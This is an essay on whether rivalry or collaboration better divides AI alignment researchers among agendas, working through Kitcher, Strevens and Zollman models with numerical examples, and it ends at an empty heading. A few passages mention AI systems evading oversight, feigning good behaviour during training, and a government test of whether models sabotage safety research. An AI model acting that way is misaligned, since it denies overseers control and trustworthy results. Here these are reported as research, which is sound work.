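# Does rivalry or collaboration produce better alignment research agendas?

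## What is being compared, and what would count as better

AI alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Suppose ten people work on it and know of two approaches, A and B. Most of them think A is more promising, a few have hopes for B, and nobody is sure that either works. If each person picks the approach with the better odds, all ten end up on A, and if A is a dead end, the group has nothing to show for its work. They could agree to split up. They could also compete for credit, and some might then move to B, where fewer people could beat them to a result. The real field has several companies, a government institute, universities and many small groups, and far more than two approaches, but it faces the same choice about which approaches people should work on and what should lead them there.

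In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher of science Kitcher (1990) set out a way to calculate the best split of people between approaches. His example was a community of chemists who could look for a molecule's structure by either of two methods. The calculation needs a success function, which gives the probability that an approach succeeds for each number of people working on it. In one version, an approach with n people succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the chance of success with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly adding people brings the probability close to p.

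If the ceiling is 50% for A and 30% for B, and k is 0.3, ten people on A have a 48% chance of success. With six on A and four on B, the chance that one of the two works is 63%, assuming, as Kitcher does to keep the algebra short, that both cannot work at once. The split does better because a seventh person on A would add about two percentage points, while the fourth person on B adds about three. But if k is 0.05, returns on A diminish so slowly that it is best to put all ten people there.

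### Alignment and its agendas

Researchers mean different things by "alignment". *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three ideals: a system that reliably does the task its developers set, a system whose use does not worsen social ills such as misinformation, and a very capable future system that does not pursue harmful aims of its own. It argues that progress on one ideal can be a setback on another. For example, stopping a chatbot from making things up improves its reliability and may reduce misinformation, but someone worried about an AI takeover may still object, since a more competent system that better understands its own situation could also be better at evading oversight. The argument is conceptual, and the paper leaves it to later experiments to find out how often such conflicts occur. Two agendas may therefore have different targets, and it makes little sense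 to ask which is better until someone chooses a target. One target broad enough for most agendas in the field is that AI systems, both present ones and much more capable ones, do what their developers and users intend, though this leaves aside many of the social questions.

A research agenda is a sustained line of work with its own view of the problem and its own methods. Arb Research sorted a year of publications into about 70 agendas for its *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. Its compilers write in *Methodology* that an agenda may be held together by similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". One agenda can span several organisations, and one organisation can pursue several agendas. The count depends on how the compilers chose to divide the work, and they say that they mostly captured work on problems already clear enough to write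 a paper about.

Four agendas give an idea of the range:

- In learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the kind that people rate highly.
- Interpretability researchers look inside a model to work out which internal processes produce its behaviour.
- Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check, for instance by having two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
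- Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what agency, goals and decisions are, in the hope that it will help with systems much stronger than today's.

Many of the people who do this work are employed by the companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The *Shallow review* estimates that more than 500 full-time staff, mainly in company teams, adjust models by optimising their output, which includes learning from feedback. Others work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Most of the rest are in university groups, non-profit research centres, training fellowships and small organisations that pursue a founder's idea.

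### Rivalry and collaboration

People in this field compete for different things. Individuals and teams compete for credit, which under the priority rule goes to whoever makes a discovery first. Losing such a race does harm, though perhaps less than scientists fear. In a doctoral thesis at MIT, Stein (2021) found that teams beaten to publication with the same result were 2.5% less likely to publish and 18% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, and that they received 20% fewer citations. The effects on their careers were modest.

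Groups also compete over agendas, meaning over whose view of the problem attracts grants, recruits and attention. A group can lose this competition without being scooped if funders come to favor another view. Companies compete for customers, investment and the most capable model. This commercial rivalry affects alignment mainly through what developers must give up to make a system safe, which is usually some of its performance. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, call this the "safety tax". They expect private companies to refuse a high tax for fear of falling behind.

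Collaboration also takes several forms. Researchers can publish their papers, code and data, run joint studies across organisations, or decide together who works on what. Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, gives the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos and the radar laboratory at MIT as examples of places that planned how scientists would keep combining their findings. In Weisberg's account, most coordination in science is neither planned nor explicit, and happens as scientists read one another's work, look at the grants and prizes on offer, and adjust.

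A field can have one of these without the others. Anthropic competes commercially with OpenAI and Google, yet its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) came with public code and datasets that any competitor could download. Anthropic shared these results without a joint project or common plan. Two university groups with nothing to sell might instead race to prove the same theorem and keep their drafts private until one publishes.

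People who are not competing do not necessarily collaborate. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) gathers complaints that researchers who study a model's behaviour and researchers who study its internals work separately and have come to use different vocabularies. This is partly because many companies do not release the weights of their best models (the numbers that make up a trained network), and outsiders without the weights can study only behaviour. A decision that a company may make for commercial reasons therefore also determines which agendas outsiders can follow on the most capable systems. Anyone who claims that rivalry helps or hurts alignment research has to specify which rivalry they mean and what the rivals were sharing at the time.

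### Three measures of a better set of agendas

The calculation for the ten researchers used one measure, the chance that at least one approach succeeds. How soon it succeeds also matters, because a late answer is worth much less if developers may soon build systems that present methods cannot control.

Accuracy and speed can conflict. Weisberg describes simulations by the philosopher Kevin Zollman in which scientists try to work out which of two hypotheses is true, learning from their own experiments and those of their contacts. Communities in which each scientist heard from only two neighbours reached the truth more often than communities in which everyone heard from everyone. But when the fully connected communities did reach it, they were about five times faster, at least with ten scientists. The best pattern of communication therefore depends on how much a planner values accuracy over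 speed. A simulation of idealised scientists cannot show how large this trade-off is in alignment research.

The remaining measure is how well the field detects failures. An approach can fail without anyone noticing until people rely on it, so a set of agendas is better if the failure of one is likely to show up under another. Dung and Mai illustrate this with ten safety methods that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten methods fail together one time in ten billion. If the methods always fail in the same circumstances, they all fail together one time in ten, and nine of them add no protection.

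Dung and Mai then judged seven actual methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. They found that learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision share five weaknesses. One arises when capability becomes very high or rises abruptly, because people cannot accurately rate work far beyond their own skills, and a sudden jump can leave a supervising model too weak to give the next one useful feedback. Another arises when a model learns early in training to feign good behaviour. Debate between models and representation engineering (a branch of interpretability that finds and alters a model's internal representation of concepts such as honesty) had mostly different weaknesses. The scores are the reasoned opinion of two researchers, who call the analysis exploratory, so the exact count deserves little weight. Shared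 weaknesses make methods more likely to fail together whatever the exact count.

An agenda that looks worse on its own can still be the better one to add. Suppose a field already has one method that fails 10% of the time and can develop only one more. If the second method also fails 10% of the time, in exactly the same cases, the risk that both fail stays at 10%. If it fails 30% of the time, but independently, that risk falls to 3%. Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour less reliable but different methods of this kind.

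Thoroughness may conflict with speed. The two proposals they credit with the fewest weaknesses also carry the highest safety tax. One is "Scientist AI", a design for systems that explain and predict without acting in the world. The other is iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined result. Nobody has yet built a leading model with either approach. A set of agendas that was very good at catching failures might therefore be slow to deliver anything, and companies in a commercial race might decline to use what it delivered.

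### Judging agendas without a test

All of this supposes that researchers can eventually tell an approach that works from one that does not. Kitcher assumes that any answer his chemists reach is "recognizably either correct or incorrect". When he turns from methods to theories, he assumes that a theory which overcomes all its known problems is true, which he calls a very optimistic assumption. He concedes in a footnote that ingenuity can keep a false theory looking plausible, though his preliminary work suggested that the simpler treatment would often not go far wrong. In Zollman's simulations, the experiments are noisy but on average point to the truth. In Weisberg's own model, scientists move about a landscape of possible approaches and learn how significant an approach's results are when they adopt it.

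In alignment, evidence often does not show which research agenda is better, or does not show it in time. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives two reasons. Much of the research is about the risks of future systems, which nobody can test yet, and finding out whether a model is deceptive requires attributing beliefs and intentions to it, which is difficult. Even a direct test may be inconclusive. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed case. That is reassuring, but the result would be the same if the models sabotaged research only in circumstances the test did not reproduce.

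Some alignment problems are outcome-gradable, meaning that a computer can score a proposed solution. Anthropic chose one for its 2026 study because it had a single objective measure of success, but said that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat.

Without a score, the field relies on the judgment of experienced people. Baig and colleagues tested how much such people agree by asking ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, to rate 135 AI-written proposals for safety research. The researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings, overall agreement was 49%. Agreement rose only for judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence, where it reached 68%. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the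 proposal. But 23% came from different expectations about such things as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% from different views of how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty.

The experiment probably makes the field look more divided than it is. The researchers compared proposals that one model wrote in answer to one question, so many may have been about equally good. When a confident researcher scored two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, others agreed 83% of the time, although this figure rests on fewer than twenty comparisons. Experienced people may well be able to tell a strong proposal from a poor one but be close to guessing among the reasonable ones. A whole agenda is presumably harder to judge than a single proposal, since its results may be years away.

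Weak feedback changes the result for the ten researchers. With six on A and four on B, the chance that one approach works was 63%. Now suppose that the approach that fails also produces something that looks like a solution, and that the field must adopt one of the two. If it chooses by coin toss, its chance of adopting a working approach is 31%, compared with 48% if everybody had worked on A. Splitting the researchers is better only if the field can pick the working approach more than about three times in four.

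The field could use both approaches at once instead of choosing between them, if they are compatible. According to Dung and Mai, interpretability-based methods and learning from feedback fit easily into how developers now train models. Debate and iterated amplification are harder to add because they assume that a system acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, whereas today's models acquire most of their abilities first.

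## 1957 to 2013: how credit for being first divides researchers among approaches

In 1957 the sociologist Robert Merton tried to explain why scientists, many of them otherwise reserved, fought so bitterly over who had discovered something first. Rubin and Schneider's *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* summarises his explanation, which was that scientists treat a discovery as the property of whoever made it first. The owner cannot sell it but gains prestige from it, through a law named after them, a Nobel Prize or election to the Royal Society. A scientist who loses such a dispute feels robbed, and onlookers who think the wrong person won often protest too. Merton quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who recalled being more competitive than most young mathematicians and expecting "no shred of recognition that I did not force".

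Merton explained why scientists race to be first. Some thirty years later, philosophers began to model whether the race also leads scientists to the right approaches.

### Kitcher's two communities of chemists

Kitcher's chemists could look for their molecule's structure with X-ray crystallography or by guessing and building models, and everyone agreed that crystallography gave a person better odds. In one country, the chemists cared only about finding the answer, so they all chose crystallography. They never found the structure, because only model-building could have worked. In a neighbouring country, the chemists wanted a famous prize. Kitcher assumed that if a method succeeded, everyone using it had an equal chance of the prize. He compared choosing a method to buying a ticket in a lottery that pays out if the method works, where each ticket is worth less as more people hold one.

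With n chemists on crystallography and m on model-building, one of the n gains by moving if

p₂(m + 1)/(m + 1) > p₁(n)/n

where p₁ and p₂ are the success functions of the two methods. A split is stable if nobody on either side gains by moving. Kitcher showed that when a few people are enough to bring each method close to its ceiling, the chemists settle at a stable split roughly in proportion to the ceilings. With ceilings of 60% and 30%, about two-thirds would use the better method. If the ceilings are close together, this does almost as well as the best possible split.

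Kitcher showed that prize-seeking chemists do better than high-minded chemists who each choose a method alone, but not that they do better than high-minded chemists who agree to split up. He mentioned such people, who would take on the less promising method for the community's sake, and said that this was an altruistic ideal of rationality, rather different from what philosophers usually meant by the word. So the result supports rivalry over uncoordinated good intentions, but leaves open how rivalry compares with deliberate collaboration.

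Kitcher thought that motives other than ambition could also spread researchers among approaches. Stubbornness and personal loyalty can keep people working on an unpopular approach without any prize. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could move the continents, yet the geologist Alexander du Toit went on developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thought geology was better off for having a few people like him.

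### Strevens's case for the priority rule

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens asked why science has its particular reward system. The priority rule, by his definition, which Rubin and Schneider quote, takes no account of effort or talent. Someone who works for ten years and finishes a week after a rival gets nothing. Strevens argued that the rule gives society a good allocation of researchers, even though it seems harsh and wasteful.

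Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, set out what the argument assumes:

- Each approach has a success function with diminishing returns.
- Researchers choose from a fixed list of approaches, and each goes where their own expected reward is highest.
- They all know the success function of every approach.
- They all know how many people are working on each approach.

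Strevens left the exact shape of the success functions unspecified because it cancels out of the analysis. The case for the priority rule also requires that, once one approach has succeeded, a later success brings society little extra benefit.

Strevens compared several ways of rewarding researchers. Under a scheme called Marge, a researcher's expected reward depends on how much they add to the chance that their own approach succeeds. Under Priority, the whole reward goes to the researchers working on the first approach to succeed, who divide it according to their contributions.

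Marge does not account for overlap between approaches. If a strong approach A is likely to succeed, some successes of a weaker approach B will add little because A will have succeeded too. Marge still rewards those successes, and so draws too many researchers to B. Priority gives no credit to an approach that finishes second. If A usually finishes first, this mainly reduces the credit for B, so more researchers choose A. Strevens argued that the result is closer to the best split.

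### An illustration with ten researchers

The numbers in this illustration are invented. With n people working on it, approach A succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − 0.7^n) and approach B with probability 0.3(1 − 0.7^n). Each extra person therefore closes 30% of the remaining gap between an approach's probability of success and its maximum, which is 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B. The two approaches succeed or fail independently, so both may work. The first approach to succeed takes all the credit, and its members share it equally. If both succeed, each is equally likely to have been first, so a double success counts as half a win for each.

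| Researchers on A and B | Chance that at least one approach works | Expected credit for each person on A | Expected credit for each person on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 58.3% | 5.8% | – |
| 9 and 1 | 61.4% | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| 8 and 2 | 63.2% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| 7 and 3 | 63.9% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| 6 and 4 | 63.7% | 7.8% | 4.2% |

If each researcher backs the approach more likely to succeed, they all choose A, and the community has a 58.3% chance of success. A planner would assign seven researchers to A and three to B, which raises the chance to 63.9%.

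Now suppose that all ten researchers start on A and care only about credit. Each expects 5.8% of it. Someone who moves to B alone has a 9% chance of making B work and, after allowing for the times when A works too, can expect 6.4% of the credit, so one person moves. Each of the nine left on A now expects 6.1% and stays, because joining the person on B would bring only 5.5%. The person on B also stays, because going back would bring only 5.8%. The split therefore settles at nine and one, with a 61.4% chance of success. The planner's split would not last among these researchers, because each of the three on B expects 4.8% and could get 6.5% by returning to A.

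Rivalry for credit therefore produces a little over half of the gain the planner could achieve. It doesn't produce the rest because everyone working on an approach gets an equal share of its credit, however little they add. The ninth person on A raises A's chance of success by only one percentage point but gets a ninth of the credit.

If researchers received credit for what they added, as Strevens assumed, they would spread out further. Under Marge, six would work on A and four on B. Priority would produce the best split, seven on A and three on B, provided that A came first in at least seven out of ten cases where both succeeded. So Strevens's argument works in this example when credit follows contribution. When everyone on the winning side shares the credit equally, the priority rule leaves one person on B instead of three.

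The size of the community matters too. With a hundred researchers and equal shares, 71 would choose A and 29 would choose B. Both approaches would then be practically at their ceilings, so no planner could do noticeably better.

But a large community can also get stuck on one approach if the alternative needs a critical mass. Kitcher considered success functions that rise slowly at first, then quickly, then level off. Suppose an approach needs four people to reach its maximum chance of success, while two people give it half that chance and one person gives it about 16% of it. Suppose also, as Kitcher does, that the two approaches cannot both work. With all ten researchers on A, each expects 6% of the credit. A researcher who moved to B alone would expect 4.7%, so nobody moves, although two who moved together would expect 7.5% each. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory head who can take a whole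 staff along, which is an early argument for groups that move together.

### What the researchers have to know

If the original ten researchers all believe that B's ceiling is 15%, when it is really 30%, the first person to move to B would expect 3.2% of the credit, against 5.8% on A. Nobody moves, and the chance of success drops back to 58.3%. A much smaller error has the same effect, since nobody chooses B if they all put its ceiling below about 27%. A planner who also believed the ceiling was 15% would still send two people to B, because even a poor second approach improves the community's chances. In this example, a shared mistake lowers the chance of success more for a community of rivals than for one with a planner.

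Muldoon and Weisberg objected that the models' results need researchers to know both the success functions and one another's choices, and they doubted that real scientists know either. They also asked what a success function's probabilities could mean. Chemists who relied on phlogiston, a substance that people once thought burning released, never had any chance of understanding chemical reactions, whereas the biologists who thought that DNA carries heredity were right from the start. So a probability such as 25% can only be somebody's estimate, and people's estimates will differ.

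To find out how much this matters, Muldoon and Weisberg simulated 500 researchers under the Marge scheme. The researchers could choose between two projects with the same ceiling, one of which needed more people to reach it. When everyone could see everyone else's choice, the simulation reproduced Strevens's results and most researchers took the harder project, as they should have. Muldoon and Weisberg then placed the researchers at random on a surface and limited how far each could see. When researchers could see a little over a third of the others, the majority switched to the easier project. When they could see less than about an eighth, nobody worked on the harder one. Researchers who see few of the others underestimate how many are working on the easier project. In the ten-person example, if nobody could see anyone else, all ten would expect 18% of the credit on A and 9% on B.

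Mistakes about the success functions did less harm. Muldoon and Weisberg gave researchers different beliefs about how easy the projects were, with the average belief correct. With true values of 0.02 and 0.03, 1% of researchers ended up on the wrong project when the typical error was 0.005, and 7% did when it was 0.02, as large as one of the true values. Muldoon and Weisberg called this considerable, but it seems rather mild for errors of that size. The effect was larger when the projects differed more in difficulty, and in a community of only 50, about 17% ended up on the wrong project with the smallest errors, this time the harder one. Muldoon and Weisberg expected the priority rule to make crowding worse in large communities, because it favours the project with the better prospects even more than Marge does.

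Kitcher had already answered part of this in 1990. He called the numerical probabilities an idealisation of judgments that scientists make anyway, such as that a method has too many people on it, or that it will get nowhere without a critical mass. The second set of simulations gives this reply some support, since errors scattered around the truth changed the split only a little in the larger community. The reply is less convincing about how much of the field researchers can see. Muldoon and Weisberg considered whether scientists might judge the whole field from the colleagues they know, but pointed out that people mostly know others who do similar work. Researchers see even less of the field when rivals keep their work secret until it is finished.

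### Herding

Strevens returned to the subject in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), which examines how the priority rule can fail. Herding here means that one research programme ends up with many more people than the best split would give it. Strevens compares the outcome with the choices of an imaginary Superintendent, who assigns scientists to programmes according to a best guess about the returns. Real funders such as the US National Science Foundation sponsor neglected areas, but Strevens thinks their power over who works on what is tiny compared with the Superintendent's.

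In one case, bias draws a greater share of scientists to a "predictive" programme than its merits justify. A braking effect may limit the damage, presumably because each newcomer to a crowded programme can expect less credit, but Strevens accepts that this effect cannot remove the bias altogether.

The two-approach example suggests how strong this brake can be. When a hundred researchers all believe that B's ceiling is 15%, about 16 of them still choose B, compared with 29 when they know the true figure. B still gets close to its ceiling, so the community loses almost nothing. With ten researchers, the same belief means that nobody chooses B. Each researcher's expected credit from A falls low enough to push people away only if there are many more researchers than A can use. This effect is the best defence of the priority rule against the charge that it causes herding, and it is a good defence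 for a crowded field with few approaches but a weaker one for a small field with many.

### Who actually receives the credit

In all these models, credit goes automatically to whoever wins. Rubin and Schneider doubt this, because a scientific community has no central office that awards prestige. Individual scientists hear of a discovery, connect it with a name, and cite that name. In 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's supposed proof that no deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics, but hardly anyone noticed. John Bell found the flaw independently and published it in the 1960s, when physicists were ready to take an interest, and he got the credit.

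Rubin and Schneider's model starts with two scientists in a network of a hundred who make the same discovery at the same time. The others hear of it through their contacts and credit the discoverer whose news reaches them. A discoverer wins the prestige if two-thirds of the community credit them. Well-connected scientists won more often, and they were mostly the ones who had been in the network longest. When Rubin and Schneider added a group whose members had mostly joined later, established scientists won 42% of contests against them, lost 17% and tied the rest, although the model gave neither group more skill. The established scientists' advantage disappeared if both groups eventually became equally large, but it could last indefinitely if the later group made up only a tenth of the community and people strongly preferred contacts like themselves.

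This also affected which approach researchers chose. Rubin and Schneider modelled a community that began with the best split between two programmes, 70 people and 30, and let newcomers choose partly by how often people like them had recently won credit in each. The community quickly moved away from the best split because its members were responding to who got noticed as well as to which programme was likely to work.

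Defenders of the older models have two good answers. First, when the whole field is watching a race, everybody soon knows who won, and Rubin and Schneider agree that such races occur. Second, the result measures how many people are on the wrong programme, which can exaggerate the harm. With the model's success functions, the best split gives a 92.2% chance that at least one programme succeeds, and moving twenty people in either direction lowers it only to 91.7%. Other success functions could make the loss larger, but this model gives little reason to expect a serious one.

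Rubin and Schneider also suggest that little-known scientists may avoid programmes full of well-connected people, because those people would get the credit for anything the little-known scientists found. That could put too many people on weak programmes. But in the example with ten researchers, B has too few people, so a second or third person who went there for this reason would help the community.

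### What the researchers are dividing themselves among

Scientists choose between methods in Kitcher's model, research programmes in Strevens's, and theories or projects in others. Bedessem (2019), in *The division of cognitive labor*, argues that this vagueness about what the options are limits how useful the models are to anyone who funds science. Suppose researchers want to treat a new bacterial disease with either a vaccine or an antibiotic. Several ways of making a vaccine might depend on the same technique for extracting proteins from the bacterium. If that technique is poor, vaccines will look less promising than antibiotics, and a model with only those two options will assign most researchers to antibiotics. But the best investment may be to improve the technique, an option the model leaves out, because that would help every vaccine project that uses it and some work on other diseases.

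Bedessem adds that approaches to a complicated subject often do not compete. Geneticists, neurobiologists and researchers who study social surroundings may each find part of the cause of some human behaviour. It would then make little sense to assign each approach a separate probability of finding the explanation.

De Langhe had replied to the first complaint in *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014), arguing that methods, programmes and theories are interchangeable for the purpose of modelling how people adopt them. This seems right for the narrow claim that an option becomes less rewarding as more people choose it, which holds for methods and theories alike. It does not help a funder decide which options belong on the list.

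De Langhe objected instead that the models take the list of theories as given, when inventing new theories takes time away from work on the old ones. De Langhe argues that if Strevens's scientists could start their own theories, the model could not explain why they would ever work on anyone else's. In De Langhe's model, a theory becomes more rewarding as more people adopt it, because they can specialise, and less rewarding as contributions accumulate. A new theory has a fixed value, so people are more likely to start one when the existing theories are nearly worked out. The simulated community therefore alternates between developing old theories and creating new ones. Competition for credit drives people towards new theories in this model, but only the benefits of working together keep them on one long enough to make progress.

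### Which of these assumptions alignment meets

Alignment researchers can see a fair amount of what others are doing, because they publish many of their results and surveys such as Arb Research's list the agendas and estimate how many people work on some of them. They see much more than the short-sighted researchers in Muldoon and Weisberg's model, though not what companies keep private. Diminishing returns are plausible for established agendas, but Kitcher's critical mass may better describe new ones and any that need large models and a team of engineers.

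Nobody knows the success functions, and Baig and colleagues found that experienced researchers often disagree about what is promising. This disagreement may even help spread effort across approaches. If opinions about B vary widely, somebody will probably be hopeful enough to try it, even if the average opinion is too low. The danger is a mistake that nearly everyone shares, and researchers who disagree about individual proposals can still share a mistake about a whole agenda.

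A more serious mismatch is that researchers in the models earn credit when an approach succeeds, while alignment researchers earn much of theirs from papers, long before anyone can tell whether the approach will work on the systems it is meant for. If A yields citable results faster than B, rivalry for credit will draw people to A even if B is more likely to solve the problem. The models give no reason to expect a good split in that case.

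Strevens's condition that a later success adds little also doesn't hold in alignment. *Herding and the quest for credit* notes that two cures for a disease can do more good than one if they help partly different patients, and the same is true of safety methods with different weaknesses. If a second working approach is worth as much as the first, the best split of the ten researchers is six and four. Marge would produce that split, but the priority rule with equal shares would still put nine people on A.

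Scooped teams in Stein's study lost only about a fifth of their citations, so finishing second is penalized less in practice than in the models. If the slower approach in the example keeps 80% of the credit when both succeed, the stable split becomes eight and two, and the chance of at least one success rises from 61.4% to 63.2%. When members of an approach share credit equally, milder rivalry therefore divides researchers between approaches better than a winner-takes-all race does.

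The models also leave out the time and effort it takes to change approach. Viola argues in *Some remark on the division of cognitive labor* that changing methods always takes such effort, so much depends on how a field trains and recruits people. The first researcher to move from A to B raises their expected credit from 5.8% to 6.4%, a gain of about a tenth, which the effort of learning new methods could easily outweigh. A mathematician who works on agent foundations cannot quickly switch to training large models, or the reverse. Newcomers have less expertise to give up, so the agendas they learn first may affect how researchers divide among approaches more than any later competition for credit.

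## 2007 to 2025: how much researchers should hear from one another

In Kitcher's model, some chemists work on the method they think is worse because they hope for a larger share of the credit. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, considered researchers who each work only on the approach they believe is best. He found that letting them see fewer of one another's results is one way to spread them over different approaches.

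### Four researchers and a new treatment

Zollman's opening example has four medical researchers, an old treatment that they understand well, and a new one that may be better or worse. They put the chance that the new one is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one. It is in fact better, but an experiment on it gives the right result only 60% of the time, so there is a 16% chance that both experiments mislead. If that happens and all four researchers hear both results, even the most optimistic drops from 66% to 46%, and nobody tests the new treatment again. Working on the old treatment teaches them nothing about the new one, so they never discover their mistake.

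If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have been about 56% confident and would have run another experiment.

With the same odds in every further experiment, all four researchers would abandon the new treatment if they shared everything and misleading results came to outnumber correct ones by two. The probability of this eventually happening is (0.4/0.6)², or 44%. If the two testers work in isolation, the more optimistic one still gives up at a deficit of two, but the other gives up at a deficit of one, which has a probability of 0.4/0.6, or 67%. The chance that both give up is only 30%. But isolation would also leave the two sceptics using the old treatment even after a colleague had become certain that the new one was better.

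### How the model works

Zollman took the general model from two economists, Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. It places researchers in a communication network, which is the pattern of who sees whose results. Each simulation goes through these steps:

1. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new method is better than the old.
2. Researchers whose belief is above 0.5 use the new method, and the rest use the old one.
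3. Each researcher sees their own results and those of their neighbours in the network.
4. Each updates their belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

A run ends when everybody uses the old method, because no new evidence can then arrive, or when everybody is more than 99.99% sure that the new method is better.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, set out a version in which the old method works half the time and the new one works with probability either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε. A researcher's odds are the probability that the new method is better divided by the probability that it is worse. After s successes in n trials of the new method, Bayes' rule gives

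new odds = old odds × ((0.5 + ε)/(0.5 − ε))^(2s − n)

so the odds rise if more than half the trials succeed and fall if fewer do.

If ε is 0.1 and the new method really works 60% of the time, ten trials will still produce four or fewer successes with probability 0.166. If there are exactly four, everyone who sees the result divides their odds that the new method is better by 2.25, which is enough to make anyone who was less than 69% sure give it up. In a complete network, all the researchers see that unlucky run at once. If each researcher has only two neighbours, just the one who ran the trials and those two neighbours see it, and the others carry on as before.

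Complete networks have an advantage because pooled results mislead less often. Five researchers with ten trials each have only a 5.7% chance of getting fewer than 25 successes in total. The danger of being misled is greatest when only one or two people are still testing the new method, because there is little other evidence to offset a bad run.

### Which networks did best

Zollman compared three kinds of network, each with about three to ten researchers, and simulated each 10,000 times with a new method that was in fact better than the old one. In the cycle, the researchers form a ring and each sees the results of two neighbours. The wheel is the same ring, but one member is also linked to everyone else. In the complete network, everyone is linked to everyone. At every size, researchers in the cycle found the better method most often, followed by those in the wheel and then those in the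 complete network. The complete network was the fastest, followed by the wheel and then the cycle.

Zollman then tested every possible network of three to six people. The six-person networks succeeded roughly 80% to 90% of the time and took about 200 to 1,400 rounds on average, though he warned that the exact success rates depend on the payoffs he chose. The best predictor of success was density, the share of possible links that exist. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few links that removing any one would have split the network in two. The five fastest had every possible link or were missing at most three. An unusually well-connected member affected reliability only through the extra links, so in this model a famous researcher whom everybody reads would be a problem only because of the added communication.

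The sparse networks were more reliable because their members switched methods less readily. After disappointing results, four times as many researchers switched in a complete six-person network as in the most reliable one. When only one person was still using the new method, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it a round later. News of good results also spreads slowly through a sparse network, which is why agreement took so long.

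These results apply only when the new method is better. When the old method is better, every network ends up using it, but sparse networks take longer. Limited communication therefore makes researchers less likely to abandon good new ideas too early, but it also keeps them working on bad ones for longer.

### Stubborn researchers

In a second version, from 2010, Zollman let researchers be uncertain about both methods. A researcher's opinion of a method is two numbers, α and β, that act like remembered successes and failures. The researcher estimates the method's success rate as α/(α + β). After s successes in n new trials, the numbers become α + s and β + n − s. Someone who starts with 2 and 2 and sees 450 successes in 1,000 trials lowers their estimate from 50% to 45%. Someone who starts with 2,000 and 2,000 and sees the same results lowers it only to 49%.

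When everyone started with numbers between 0 and 4, the cycle again beat the complete network. Zollman then allowed much larger starting numbers, which made the researchers more stubborn. As the maximum rose, the complete network improved and the cycle got worse. The two did about equally well at a maximum of around 3,000, and beyond that the complete network was better. Stubborn researchers hardly react to a run of bad results, so they don't need a sparse network to protect them from it. A sparse network also gives them too little evidence to change their minds.

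Many communities that were both stubborn and poorly connected had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) compares them to communities that never agree. Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, meaning a variety of approaches that lasts long enough for people to test each one but ends in agreement. Either stubbornness or limited communication can provide this, but together they can make the variety permanent.

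### When the effect disappears

Rosenstock and colleagues repeated the simulations with a wider range of parameter values. Zollman had used methods that worked 50% and 50.1% of the time, which are very hard to tell apart. In a round of 1,000 trials, the better method produces fewer than 500 successes about 46% of the time. If it worked 52.5% of the time, this would happen in only about 5% of rounds.

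The advantage of the cycle over the complete network shrank when any of three things changed:

- **The methods differed more.** With ten researchers and 1,000 trials each per round, the advantage was below two percentage points when the better method worked 51% of the time, and it was zero from 52.5% upwards.
- **Each researcher ran more trials per round.** Short runs of bad luck then became rarer.
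- **The community was larger.** With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better method in 99.12% of runs and the cycle in 100%. But the complete network took 20 rounds on average, and the cycle took 1,977.

Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the complete network do better than the cycle in this model, so Zollman was right about which network did better wherever they could detect a difference, but wrong to think the difference would persist at every setting. In his 2025 survey, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman accepts that diversity has little value when a problem is easy.

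Rosenstock and colleagues let a community take as long as it needed. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024), in *Group problem solving*, imposed a deadline and measured what share of researchers favoured the better method when time ran out. The two methods worked 50% and 49% of the time. With a deadline of 2,000 rounds, communities of up to eight did best with as few links as possible, but those of twelve or more did best with about 35% of the possible links. With a deadline of 10,000 rounds, the best share for large communities fell to about 20%, so a planner who has less time should want more communication.

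Networks with similar averages can also differ in how often everybody ends up wrong. Among 48 researchers, an average of about 80% were using the better method after 2,000 rounds, both in a network with 4% of the possible links and in one with 78%. Most runs of the sparse network ended with roughly that share. In the dense network, everybody used the better method in about three-quarters of the runs and nobody did in the rest. If it is enough for somebody to be working on the right approach, the sparse network is much safer.

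Jonard and colleagues also divided 96 researchers into tightly connected groups with very few links between them, then redirected some links at random. After 2,000 rounds, groups of 12 to 24 with about a tenth of their links redirected did particularly well. Each group could reach its own view, and its outside links let other groups correct that view. This arrangement seems more practical than a cycle because colleagues can still talk freely.

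### Sharing evidence and sharing opinions

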